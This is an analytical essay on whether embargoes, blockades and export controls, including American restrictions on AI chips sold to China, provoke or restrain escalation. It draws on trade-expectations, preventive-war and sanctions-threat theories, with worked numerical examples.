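# Does cutting off a rival's supplies provoke the escalation it is meant to prevent? Embargoes, blockades and the restriction of AI chips

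## What is a supply cutoff, and what would count as escalation?

A supply cutoff is a sustained, deliberate refusal by one state to let a rival obtain an input it needs, such as oil, grain, machine tools or computer chips. The state imposing the cutoff is called the sender, and its rival the target. Governments have used cutoffs for centuries, in wartime to deprive enemy forces of materials and in peacetime as an alternative to fighting. Critics have long argued that a cutoff can provoke the escalation it is meant to prevent. Their standard example is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. Since October 2022, the debate has extended to American restrictions on selling China AI chips (the advanced processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models) and the machines that make them.

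Whether a cutoff provoked escalation depends on what the sender wanted from it, what we count as escalation, and what would have happened without the cutoff.

### Embargo, blockade and export controls

An embargo is a legal ban on selling to the target. It may cover all trade or a single category of goods, such as petroleum. In international law it counts as a sanction, not an act of war, according to Médecins Sans Frontières' The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Unless the United Nations Security Council makes the ban binding on everyone, it binds only people and companies under the jurisdiction of the country imposing it, so the target can still buy the goods from any third country willing to sell.

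A blockade uses armed force to stop anyone, including neutrals, from sending goods to the target. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law says that a blockade is an act of war and that the blockading state must declare it, state its limits, give neutral ships time to leave, and be able to enforce it. The United Nations definition of aggression lists the blockade of a state's ports or coasts alongside invasion and bombardment. So a state that imposes a blockade has escalated militarily before the target responds. This is presumably why the Kennedy administration called its naval ring around Cuba in 1962 a "quarantine".

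Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods, services or technology abroad. Their severity depends on how officials treat the applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives the example of the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. American officials used to review applications to sell it to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. A rule of January 2026 replaced this with case-by-case review, on condition that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. The licence requirement stayed in force throughout, but it amounted to an embargo on the chip only under the earlier policy. American controls also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, so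 they can bind sellers outside the United States.

### What the sender wants

One purpose of a cutoff is denial, which means keeping the target weaker whether or not it changes its conduct. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", a goal that did not depend on any concession from China.

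Compellence is pressure meant to make the target do something or stop doing something, with relief promised in return. The economist Thomas Schelling chose the term and described a case that fits it in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. In June 1945 French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Rather than try to dislodge them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew.

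With deterrence, the sender threatens a cutoff to keep the target from acting. Broadberry and Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare in Modern History*, give the League of Nations as an example. The League's founders had seen what blockade did in the First World War and hoped the threat of another would deter ambitious powers from aggression. Whatever its effect on smaller states, the threat did not deter Italy or Japan.

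The threat of a cutoff can deter a rival only while the goods are still flowing. Once the sender carries out the threat, the threat has failed to prevent the act it was aimed at, and the sender must then justify the cutoff as compellence, denial, or a warning about some further step.

Schelling also insisted that a threat needs an assurance, because "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". The target has to believe that supplies will continue if it behaves, or resume if it complies. Denial carries no such assurance. Broadberry and Harrison draw a similar distinction between coercive sanctions, which are conditional, and constraining sanctions, which aim to weaken the adversary in every direction. They class economic warfare as constraining. But a single licensing rule can serve several purposes at once, or different purposes for different officials, and the target has to guess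 which. In the passage on chips, Sullivan also praised the 2022 technology restrictions on Russia as a way to impose costs on adversaries and, over time, to reduce what they could do on the battlefield. A Chinese official who read the speech could reasonably have concluded that no concession would bring the chips back.

### Who depends on whom

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains where the leverage comes from. Trade benefits both sides, but it seldom leaves them equally exposed, because one can usually replace the other more easily as a supplier or customer. If one country could find a new buyer in a month but its partner would need five years to find a new seller, only the first could credibly threaten to stop trading, even though the same sum of money changes hands.

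*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates how much two countries would each lose if trade between them stopped. It uses a table of who buys what from whom across eighty economies and fifty industries, and a computer model that cuts trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn. In the model, a buyer that loses a supplier turns to its remaining suppliers, in proportion to what it already bought from each, but this does not replace all the lost trade. Because inputs complement one another, a shortage of one also limits production when the others are plentiful. The paper measures each country's loss as a share of its own economic activity. In the median pair, one country's loss is more than four times the other's, and the losses are close to equal in only about one pair in seven. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their activity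 in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. In a break with any of its seventy-nine partners, the United States would lose a smaller share than the partner. The same is true of China, except in a break with the United States.

Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with a different model. They concluded that China has outsized influence over its trading partners while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This result and the previous one can both be true, although they sound like opposites, because a country can be the stronger party in every pair and still have less influence than its size would suggest. Bhattathiripad and Veetil also object that the Liu and Yang model has no production network through which a shortage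 could spread.

Neither result is much help with chips, though. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's main figures come from cutting all trade between two countries, while a chip control cuts one input. A country with more leverage overall may still rely on its rival for a material that makes up very little of their trade. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain dominated by one or a few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace. The importance of chokepoints is disputed. Emily Kilcrease reviewed twenty cases of American economic pressure in *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026) and concluded that individual chokepoints matter less than the overall balance of leverage, and that targets will always adapt.

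The chip industry has chokepoints at almost every stage. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips, mostly with American design software. The chips are made mainly by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced of these machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that this gives Europe "great leverage". Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern. The United States therefore needs Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese cooperation to impose a complete cutoff.

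A country that cuts off supplies at one stage of the supply chain can easily become a target at another. The United States depends on China for some raw materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips and a good deal of military electronics. MITRE's *Strategic Economics* (2024) lists American overreliance on China for critical materials among the risks to national security.

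### Three kinds of response, and what "backfired" means

A cutoff can lead to retaliation, counter-mobilisation or armed escalation. Retaliation means economic measures by the target against the sender, such as cutting off minerals. Counter-mobilisation is a state-led shift of money, industry and military preparation to escape or withstand the cutoff. Armed escalation is the threat or use of military force by either side. A target may do all three, or it may spend decades on self-sufficiency without using force.

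Counter-mobilisation and armed escalation can be hard to separate. Before the Second World War, the Axis powers expected to be economically isolated once fighting began. According to Broadberry and Harrison, they loosened their ties with likely enemies in advance and identified territories whose conquest would make them more self-sufficient. Identifying those territories is counter-mobilisation, and it becomes armed escalation only when the army is sent to take them. Angry language alone counts as neither. Vladimir Putin called Western sanctions "akin to a declaration of war" in March 2022, but such a remark counts as armed escalation only if it comes with a threat of force.

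A cutoff backfires if it leaves the sender further from its purpose than it would have been without the cutoff, so what backfiring looks like depends on the purpose. People often say that a cutoff backfired when they mean that it failed, leaving the sender no nearer its purpose.

Denial backfires when the target invests in a substitute industry and, after some years, ends up stronger, with capacity it would otherwise never have built. This defeats denial in the long run, but it is not an attack on anyone. The sender may still have achieved its aim if its lead mattered most in the years before the substitute was ready. A cutoff can also take effect late. Broadberry and Harrison sketch a two-period model. In the first period, the target runs down its stocks and takes supplies from civilians, so its fighting power holds up and the cutoff seems useless. In the second, its reserves are gone and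 the loss of supplies begins to weaken it.

If the purpose was compellence, the sign of a backfire is that the target does more of what the sender objected to. Truman's threat would have backfired if the French had then seized a second valley. Retaliation is weaker evidence, since a target may hit back to get better terms and then settle. The test for deterrence is narrower still, since a deterrent threat backfires if it provokes the attack it was meant to prevent.

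War is still a serious matter for a sender whose aim was denial. A cutoff can weaken the target as intended and also start a war with it, so whether it achieves its purpose and whether it risks armed escalation should be assessed separately.

### Would the response have been milder without the cutoff?

The causal effect of a cutoff on escalation is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is how severe the target's response is with the cutoff and *Y*₀ is how severe it would have been at the same moment without it. We can observe only one of the two. *Y*₀ also depends on the alternative to the cutoff, which might be unrestricted trade, a narrower ban, or a military build-up in place of economic pressure.

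A war that follows an embargo does not settle the matter, because senders do not pick their targets at random. They tend to cut off states that are already arming, threatening their neighbours or invading them, and such states are likelier to fight in any case. A comparison between states that suffered a cutoff and states that did not therefore mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the cutoff + difference there would have been anyway

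Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 targets go to war within five years, compared with 5 of every 100 other states. If 24 of those 100 targets would have gone to war without the cutoff, the cutoff accounts for 6 of the 25 additional cases and the sender's choice of targets accounts for the other 19. The choice of targets can also make cutoffs look safer than they are, if senders that fear war avoid cutting off their most dangerous rivals.

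Comparing the same country before and after a cutoff is of limited use. The Axis powers changed their economies and war plans because they expected a cutoff, so part of its effect came before the cutoff itself. In such cases, the useful comparison may be with a world in which nobody expected a cutoff, which is even harder to reconstruct.

Causes can also depend on one another. The Allied blockade sharply reduced what Germany could import during the First World War, and many accounts blame it for the hunger deaths there. But Broadberry and Harrison point out that Germany's own food production fell by a larger absolute amount, because the army took young men and horses off the farms and the war industries took the nitrates that would have gone into fertiliser. Neither the blockade nor the mobilisation would have had the same effect without the other. An embargo may contribute to a war in the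 same way. It may be decisive if the target is already in the middle of an invasion it will not abandon, and close to harmless if it is not. So even if an embargo clearly helped cause one war, we can infer little about the next case unless the other causes are present there too.

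## Why might a rival answer a cutoff with war?

A state that loses its supply of oil or machine tools can give in, do without, or fight. Fighting looks like the worst option, because the cutoff has weakened the target and the sender is often the stronger country to begin with. Anyone who thinks that cutoffs cause wars therefore has to explain why the target's leaders thought giving in and doing without were even worse.

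### Leaders who expect trade to end

The best-known explanation is trade expectations theory, which the political scientist Dale Copeland set out in a 1996 article and in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He wanted to settle an old dispute between liberal and realist scholars of international relations. Liberals hold that trade keeps the peace because war would destroy that trade. Realists hold that trade makes states vulnerable, and that vulnerable states may seize what they need. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on the book, considerable evidence supports both claims.

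Copeland argues that a country's dependence on trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on whether its leaders expect that trade to last. If they do, they keep the peace, because trade makes the country richer and in time stronger. If they come to believe that others will cut off supplies or markets, they foresee decline and begin to see war as the lesser evil.

In his reply to three political scientists' reviews of the book, published in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), he explained how he measures dependence. Suppose a closed economy produces 100 units a year. Trade lets it specialise, and output rises to 110. If the trade then stops, output falls to 85, because its industries now rely on foreign inputs and customers. The country therefore has 25 units at stake. Liberals count only the 10 units it gained, and realists count only the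 15-unit fall below the original 100. A partner that also started at 100, gained 7 from the trade and would fall to 95 has only 12 at stake, so it has less to lose if it threatens to end the trade.

The value of a trade is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do. In the Bloomberg podcast *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland compared critical inputs to petrol, which is perhaps one percent of a car's weight but is needed to make it move. If he is right, a ban on one small input could alarm a government as much as a broad tariff.

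Copeland's theory rests on strong assumptions, which he states openly. He assumes that leaders care only about the state's long-run security, not their citizens' welfare or their own jobs. He also assumes that they calculate rationally, give the future as much weight as the present, face no domestic constraints, and have to guess what their partners will do. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six things that Copeland thinks can make a partner less reliable, most of which the dependent state can do little about. They include the partner's fear of the dependent state's growth, the depletion of the partner's raw materials, and a legislature that dislikes the partner government's trade policy.

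Sellers can turn pessimistic as well as buyers. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applies the theory to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. After a large gas field was discovered in eastern Ukraine in 2010, Russian leaders could foresee Ukraine no longer needing their gas and selling its own to Europe. Copeland thinks this added to President Putin's sense that it was "now or never". But he says that most accounts put fear of NATO and the wish to rebuild an empire first, and that the gas only reinforced these motives. It is hard to say how much the gas added, and nearly every case presents the same difficulty.

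Richard Maass, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, argues that fear of decline can be indistinguishable from a desire to rise. A government that means to dominate its region needs resources to do so, and will see any restriction on them as a threat to its survival. In that case, the ambition explains both the war and the cutoff. Much of the argument about Japan in 1941 is over whether the ambition or the fear of decline came first.

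Copeland's evidence has a different problem, which is that it comes only from conflicts. He studied forty periods of crisis and war among the great powers between 1790 and 1991. By his count, economic interdependence mattered in thirty of them, and his theory fits nearly all of the thirty, while liberal theory fits about a tenth. Morelli and Sonno object that if trade kept two powers from quarrelling, the pair never entered his sample, so the count was bound to go against the liberals. Benjamin Fordham makes the same objection and gives the example of Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Morelli and Sonno also ran their own statistical test and found that armed disputes were less likely between countries that did a larger share of their trade with each other. This result supports the liberals, although the test measures present trade and is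 weak evidence about expectations of future trade.

The third reviewer, Patrick Shea, asked how far ahead leaders look, since a country that falls to 85 could rebuild its old industries and return to 100 instead of fighting. Copeland replied that its rivals might have reached 115 or 130 by then, and that security depends on relative strength. Shea also pointed out that once trade has stopped, expectations of trade cannot fall further, so the theory seems to predict war before a cutoff and not after it. Copeland responded that leaders try diplomacy first, and fight when they conclude that trade will not resume.

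Historians can at least test that reply. If Copeland is right, leaders should decide on war after they lose hope of regaining supplies, and a believable offer to restore those supplies should halt the preparations. If the war plans were made before the cutoff and went ahead whatever the sender offered, he is wrong about that case.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the prospect of slower growth does not by itself explain why anyone would start a war, since war is also costly and destructive. The two governments could settle on almost any terms and both avoid the cost of fighting.

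### Preventive war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made the question of why rational states fight central to the study of war. Because fighting destroys things, some peaceful settlement should nearly always leave both sides better off than a war would. Fearon argued that rational states miss it for two main reasons. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff. The second, which he calls a commitment problem, is that states can see a good settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it, because no court or police force will enforce it.

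Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines it as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. In Fearon's account, the declining state strikes because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders saw Russia's army growing. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Germany could not have relied much on a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war alone.

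In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out the most that a rising state can offer a declining one to avoid war. The rising state can give up everything in dispute now, but it can credibly promise only those future concessions it will still have reason to make once it is stronger. If the present and future concessions together are worth less to the declining state than war now, it will fight.

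In a cutoff, the target is the state losing strength. Suppose that the sender and the target dispute something, such as a province, that yields 1 a year forever. Income next year counts for *d* times as much as income today, with *d* somewhere between 0 and 1, so owning the province forever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). The target would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a later war with probability *p*₂. A war costs it *c*, and the winner keeps the province. For the target, fighting now is worth

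*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If it waits, the best it can get this year is the whole yield of 1. From next year the sender will offer just enough to make war not worth the target's while, which is the value of a war fought then. The target therefore fights now if

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*[*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

If *d* = 0.9, the province is worth 10 in all. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, fighting now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 9*p*₂, so the target fights if *p*₂ will be lower than about 0.43. A small drop in the target's odds, from 50 to 43 percent, is enough for war even though the sender is offering the entire province for a year.

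Now suppose the cutoff also weakens the target immediately, so that *p*₁ is already down to 0.4. Fighting now is then worth only 3, and the target will attack only if *p*₂ will be below about 0.32. The target therefore fights if its chance of winning will drop from 50 to 40 percent over a year, but not if the same drop comes on the first day and goes no further. The slower cutoff is more dangerous because it gives the target time to attack before it loses strength.

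A cutoff usually takes time to weaken its target, which is a problem for senders because the target can go to war in the meantime. Most states hold stocks, and in Broadberry and Harrison's two-period model, the target lives off its reserves before the shortage weakens it. A target that sees a sudden cutoff coming can also act before it starts. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* summarises a model by Daniel McCormack and Henry Pascoe in which overly severe sanctions can push a state to arm quickly, or to attack before the sanctions arrive.

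A government that thinks only about the next year or two has little reason to start a preventive war. If *d* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the target takes the year's income instead of fighting, however far its chances of winning are about to fall, even if war costs it nothing. So this explanation also depends on how far ahead leaders look, which is the question Shea raises.

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as with uneven economic growth. A cutoff, by contrast, is a decision that the sender can reverse. The sender might try to keep the peace by resuming deliveries, but this would not restore the target's confidence, because the sender could stop them again. It would have to give something it could not take back, such as enough oil to refill the target's reserves. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength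 in this way. He reads the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example. But a sender that wants to deny the target supplies will not want to make such a concession.

Monteiro and Debs doubt that the preventive war model explains much. They argue that economic shifts as large and fast as the model needs are extremely rare, and that weaker states have also started major wars while they were gaining ground, when by the model's logic they should have waited. They propose a different commitment problem, in which the stronger state cannot credibly promise to stop exploiting its control over world trade. The weaker state expects to lose part of whatever it builds, so it builds less.

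Suppose that spending *I* on industry produces output worth 2√*I*. A state that keeps everything it produces will spend 1 and gain 1 after costs. If it expects to keep only a quarter of the output, it will spend just 1/16, and the two states together will gain about 0.44, less than half of what was possible. When the future growth lost in this way is worth more than the two sides' combined costs of war, there is no peaceful bargain that both prefer to fighting. The problem is worse for a weak state, because it cannot use the threat of war to get better terms.

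One of their examples, which I would not rely on, is Germany. Its economy grew from 31 percent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 43 percent in 1938, and it declared war on the United States in December 1941.

Germany was already at war with Britain and the Soviet Union, and the United States was aiding Britain, so Hitler had reasons for the declaration that had little to do with blocked growth.

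If a war was preventive, the records should show leaders comparing their chances now with their chances later, and perhaps choosing when to attack based on when their reserves would run out. If they expected their chances to improve, or attacked years after the cutoff had done its damage, the explanation fails. If Monteiro and Debs are right, leaders should complain more about stunted economic growth than about military timetables, and wars should be rarer where trade agreements constrain the stronger state.

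### When there is no trade left to lose

Part of the cost of a war is the trade that it interrupts, and a cutoff removes that cost in advance. To see the effect, let the target's cost of war be *c*₁ now and *c*₂ later, so that it fights now if

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*₁ > 1 + *d*[*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*₂]

Suppose that war lowers the target's payoff by 0.5, and by another 0.5 if there is still trade to lose, and that the target's chance of winning is 0.5 now and 0.4 later. If trade continues this year but will stop by next year, fighting now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4.15, so the target waits. If trade has already stopped, fighting now is worth 4.5 and waiting is still worth 4.15, so the target attacks.

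However, if the target will have trade to lose in both years and its chances still fall to 0.4, it fights, because fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.7. Waiting is less attractive because a target that still depends on the sender next year will have to accept worse terms then. In this model, lasting trade keeps the peace mainly by preventing the fall in *p*₂, and the level of *c* matters much less than whether it is about to change.

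The level matters more when the two sides are unsure of each other's costs. In the model of Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, each government knows its own cost of war better than its rival does, and misreports it to get better terms. Sometimes the two claims are incompatible and war follows. The probability of peace is

[(*K*₁ + *K*₂)/*η*]², up to a maximum of 1

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the consumption that each country would expect to lose in a war, and *η* measures the uncertainty. If the combined cost is just high enough to guarantee peace and then falls by a tenth, the chance of war goes from zero to 19 percent.

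Mayer and colleagues applied the model to Russia and Ukraine, setting the chance of war at zero in 1995. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. They estimate that this reduced Ukraine's losses in a war by nearly two percentage points of consumption, but raised the probability of war by more than five points, because a Ukraine with less to lose would concede less. Here the country that became less willing to compromise was the one that had reduced the trade, and that Russia later invaded. A sender that makes itself less dependent may also bargain harder. Still, the figures come from a simulation, and Russia had seized Crimea before Ukraine's imports collapsed.

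*The Fragmentation Paradox*, by the same economists (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. Méjean said on the VoxTalk podcast *The Safety Paradox* that a 20-point rise in American tariffs on China would increase the probability of war by 2 percent.

This reasoning applies best to a cutoff that stops most of a country's trade. A ban on one input may be painful but still leave the country with nearly all its other trade to lose. If the fear of losing trade had restrained a government, we would expect its leaders to have worried about the economic damage of war before the cutoff and stopped worrying afterwards. If they attacked while they still had large markets at risk, some other motive must have been stronger than that fear.

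### Demands the target cannot accept

A target will refuse the sender's demand if complying, together with any further concessions it expects to have to make, would hurt it more than the cutoff does. It may then do without the supplies rather than fight. War becomes likely when a crippling cutoff comes with an extreme demand, so that enduring the cutoff and complying both look worse than fighting. Truman's threat to de Gaulle in 1945 was crippling, but he demanded only that French troops leave one valley.

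A sensible sender may demand too much because it does not know how much the target will bear. Fearon analyses a simple version in which one state makes a single demand and the other accepts or fights. Suppose that each state has an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1. War would cost the sender 0.1, and the sender believes the target's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.4. The sender could demand half the prize without risking war. Its average payoff is highest if it demands 0.65, but the target then fights 37.5 percent of the time. Asking the target about its costs would not help, because any target would say they were low.

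Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, though no cutoff was involved. Russian leaders were so sure Japan would not dare to attack that they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if they struck at once. According to Fearon, Japan could not have convinced the Russians of its strength without giving away how it planned to win.

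A state may refuse even a small demand if it seems to be the first of many. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon suggests that a small state may also fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Drezner (1998) includes the same concern in the model of sanctions in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, where the target weighs the conflicts it expects in future as well as the immediate cost.

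But the fear of endless demands may not be enough to cause war. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which the weaker state gives way step by step and never fights, provided each concession shifts the military balance only slightly. It fights only if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would change the odds abruptly. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, that concession must shift the odds by at least about 11 percentage points. On this reasoning, a sender runs more risk by demanding one decisive asset than by demanding a long series of minor ones.

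If the sender wants only denial, complying brings no relief, and whether the target fights depends on how well it can do without.

Negotiating records would support this explanation if they showed that the sender raised its demands during the talks, or that the target offered part of what the sender wanted and asked for guarantees about the rest. If the target turned down a modest demand that came with solid guarantees, the size of the demand cannot have been the reason.

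### Politics inside the target

The arguments so far treat a state as if it were one person. Copeland thinks domestic politics hardly ever decides questions of war and peace, so this simplification does little harm. Fearon also leaves domestic politics out of his models, but he considers it important.

Shortages may increase public support for the rival's government, although senders often hope they will turn people against it. The government can blame foreigners for hardships that are partly its own doing, and treat anyone who favours a settlement as disloyal. This makes it harder for the government to give in. But it does not explain why the government would attack, because with public support it can also endure the cutoff.

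A shift of power towards hardliners is more dangerous. Trade gives importers, exporters and their bankers a reason to argue for good relations, and a cutoff takes away that reason and much of their money. The armed forces and the makers of substitutes for the lost imports can expect bigger budgets. Officials who promised that moderate behaviour would keep trade open lose the argument. Fordham notes that some groups profit when trade shrinks, and might even encourage hostility for that purpose.

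Fordham also disputes Copeland's evidence that domestic politics hardly matters, which seems to rest on how seldom leaders mention it in their deliberations. If the moderates have already gone, the leaders who remain agree and have no need to discuss domestic politics. His example is Japan, where assassinations helped determine who was left to decide. But this happened before the oil embargo, so it is better evidence about the causes of the war than about the effects of the cutoff.

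Leaders may also fight to keep their jobs. Sand and Freeman (2022), in *The Russian Sanctions Regime and the Risk of Catastrophic Success*, describe Japanese leaders in 1941 who believed they would lose power whether they did nothing or gave way. If war has a one-in-five chance of success, it gives such a leader a one-in-five chance of staying in office, while the alternatives give none. The war may be a terrible risk for the country, but soldiers and civilians will suffer most of the harm.

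The order of events is the best evidence of whether a cutoff led to war through domestic politics. If moderates lost their posts after the cutoff and before the decision to fight, the cutoff may have helped to remove them. If hardliners were already in charge, or the leaders who chose war were secure in office, the cutoff probably did not lead to war in this way. It is difficult to measure whether the public rallied behind a dictatorship, because people there have good reason to tell pollsters that they support the government. Speeches about national survival do not settle much either, because leaders would give them whether they feared the country's decline or a coup.

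## How could a cutoff restrain a rival instead?

Losing oil or machine tools may give a government more reason to fight, but it also makes the government less able to. Supporters of cutoffs think this loss of ability usually matters more. They add that the threat of a cutoff may be enough to restrain a rival.

### Weakening the target and gaining time

The simplest argument for denial is that an army cannot use what it does not have. Denial works best if the target's forces cannot do without the input, its stocks are small and nobody else will sell it more. The French army in the Aosta Valley came close to meeting these conditions in 1945, but few targets are so exposed. Timing also matters, because a target that expects the shortage to weaken it gradually has a motive for preventive war.

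A cutoff can make rearmament more expensive even if smugglers get around it. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on missiles that cost $1 million each, and a cutoff forces it to buy parts from smugglers, which raises the cost of a missile to $1.25 million. The same budget now buys 80 missiles instead of 100. But if the government is determined to have 100, it will spend $125 million and take the extra $25 million from civilians. The cutoff will then have made the country poorer, but it will still get as many missiles. Higher prices therefore restrain a government most when it has other things it wants to spend money on, and least when it thinks war is near.

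Governments have relied on denial for decades to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the scholar R. Scott Kemp thinks they have relied on it too much, and calls it "misguided" to believe that most countries' ability to build a bomb depends on what they can buy abroad. A defender of denial can answer that delay is useful even if the target eventually succeeds. If a weapon would take five years with imported equipment and twelve without it, the sender gains seven years in which to arm, find allies or negotiate. But the sender has to use those years well, and a target that sees it arming may act before they are up.

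A cutoff may also show resolve, because it costs the sender money and is therefore more convincing than a diplomatic protest. This helps only if the target doubted the sender's resolve and takes the cutoff as a warning of firmer measures. The target might instead conclude that the sender restricted trade because it was unwilling to fight. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) lists six statistical studies of sanctions that took military threats or strength into account, none of which found that force helped to win concessions. Drezner thinks this fits the view that governments use economic pressure as a substitute for force. If targets share that view, they will learn little from an embargo about the sender's willingness to go to war.

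### Why a threat may work better than the cutoff itself

A country that has carried out its threat to cut off supplies can only offer to resume them, and this offer loses value as its rival learns to manage without them.

Suppose that a target would lose 10 from a cutoff, mostly in the first year while its factories redesign their products around other parts, and 6 from giving in. If it believes the threat, it gives in. But if it holds out and loses the 10, its factories no longer need the sender's parts. Giving in would then mean losing another 6 and recovering very little, so the target has strong reason to stand firm.

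Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, think that many targets are in this position. A firm that loses its supplier signs contracts elsewhere, changes its business or closes, and lifting the sanctions undoes none of this. Morgan and Kobayashi cite earlier research finding that targets who yield to imposed sanctions do so within months. They suggest that such a target may not give in to the threat alone because it is waiting to see whether the sender will enforce the ban, since firms will evade a ban that nobody polices.

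This argument applies better to ordinary goods than to chokepoints. If the target needs ten years to replace an input, the shortage keeps hurting and the offer to resume supplies stays valuable, so the sender keeps its leverage for longer. But the target also has more time to worry about its decline.

### Targets that give in early

The most widely used list of sanctions, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, covers about 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counts 34 percent of them as successes. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that the political scientist Robert Pape concluded that only five of the forty claimed successes were real, and that force, used directly or indirectly, had settled eighteen of the forty.

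However, only five cases on the list ended with a threat. Several theorists argue that the list therefore leaves out most of the successes, because a target that would rather give in than lose its supplies has good reason to give in before the cutoff starts. *The success and use of economic sanctions* (Smith, 1995) models a sender that does not know how determined its target is, and finds that any target that is going to yield does so at the threat stage or soon afterwards. Lacy and Niou (2004) reached a similar result with a model in which neither side is sure of the other's resolve. They added that senders must sometimes impose sanctions that are unlikely to succeed after a threat has failed, because targets would otherwise soon stop believing their threats.

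To see how much this could distort the record, suppose that in 100 disputes, 60 targets would rather give in than suffer a cutoff and 40 would not. Fifty of the 60 yield to the threat. The sender cuts off the other 50 targets, and ten of them yield. Counting only the imposed cutoffs gives a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy worked in 60 of the 100 disputes. Cutoffs will also look more dangerous than they are, because the 50 targets cut off include all 40 that would not give in, and those were probably the most likely to fight anyway.

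To test the argument, Drezner used 195 cases in which the United States pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American officials make such threats through a formal procedure, so outsiders can observe them. In 69 percent of the cases, the United States never imposed sanctions. Threats alone won significant concessions two-thirds of the time, while imposed sanctions won them 42 percent of the time. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did.

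A government that gives way over fishing nets may still refuse to give up a province. Drezner accepts that sanctions might fail more often in security disputes, but still expects threats to succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi did not find this pattern when they studied 625 threats made between 1945 and 2005, in disputes of every kind. Of those threats, 21 percent succeeded. Senders imposed sanctions after 285 of the failed threats, and 33 percent of those sanctions succeeded.

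Both findings are consistent with part of the selection argument. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, 134 of the 227 successes came at the threat stage, so a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would still miss most of them. But the theory behind the argument implies that threats should work better when the issue matters more to the sender, and Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats over military and territorial disputes worked worse. In another 206 cases, the target did not yield and the sender imposed nothing, which cannot have made later threats more believable. A seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, drawing on cases from 1945 to 2012, similarly concluded that threats of sanctions are particularly ineffective against security problems such as nuclear proliferation, and that failed threats damage the sender's credibility.

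In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons a credible threat. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have since deterred countries from starting weapons programmes, though they have failed to stop those already under way. Countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection had too much to lose, so the only governments that went ahead were isolated ones that sanctions could hardly hurt. He supports this with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

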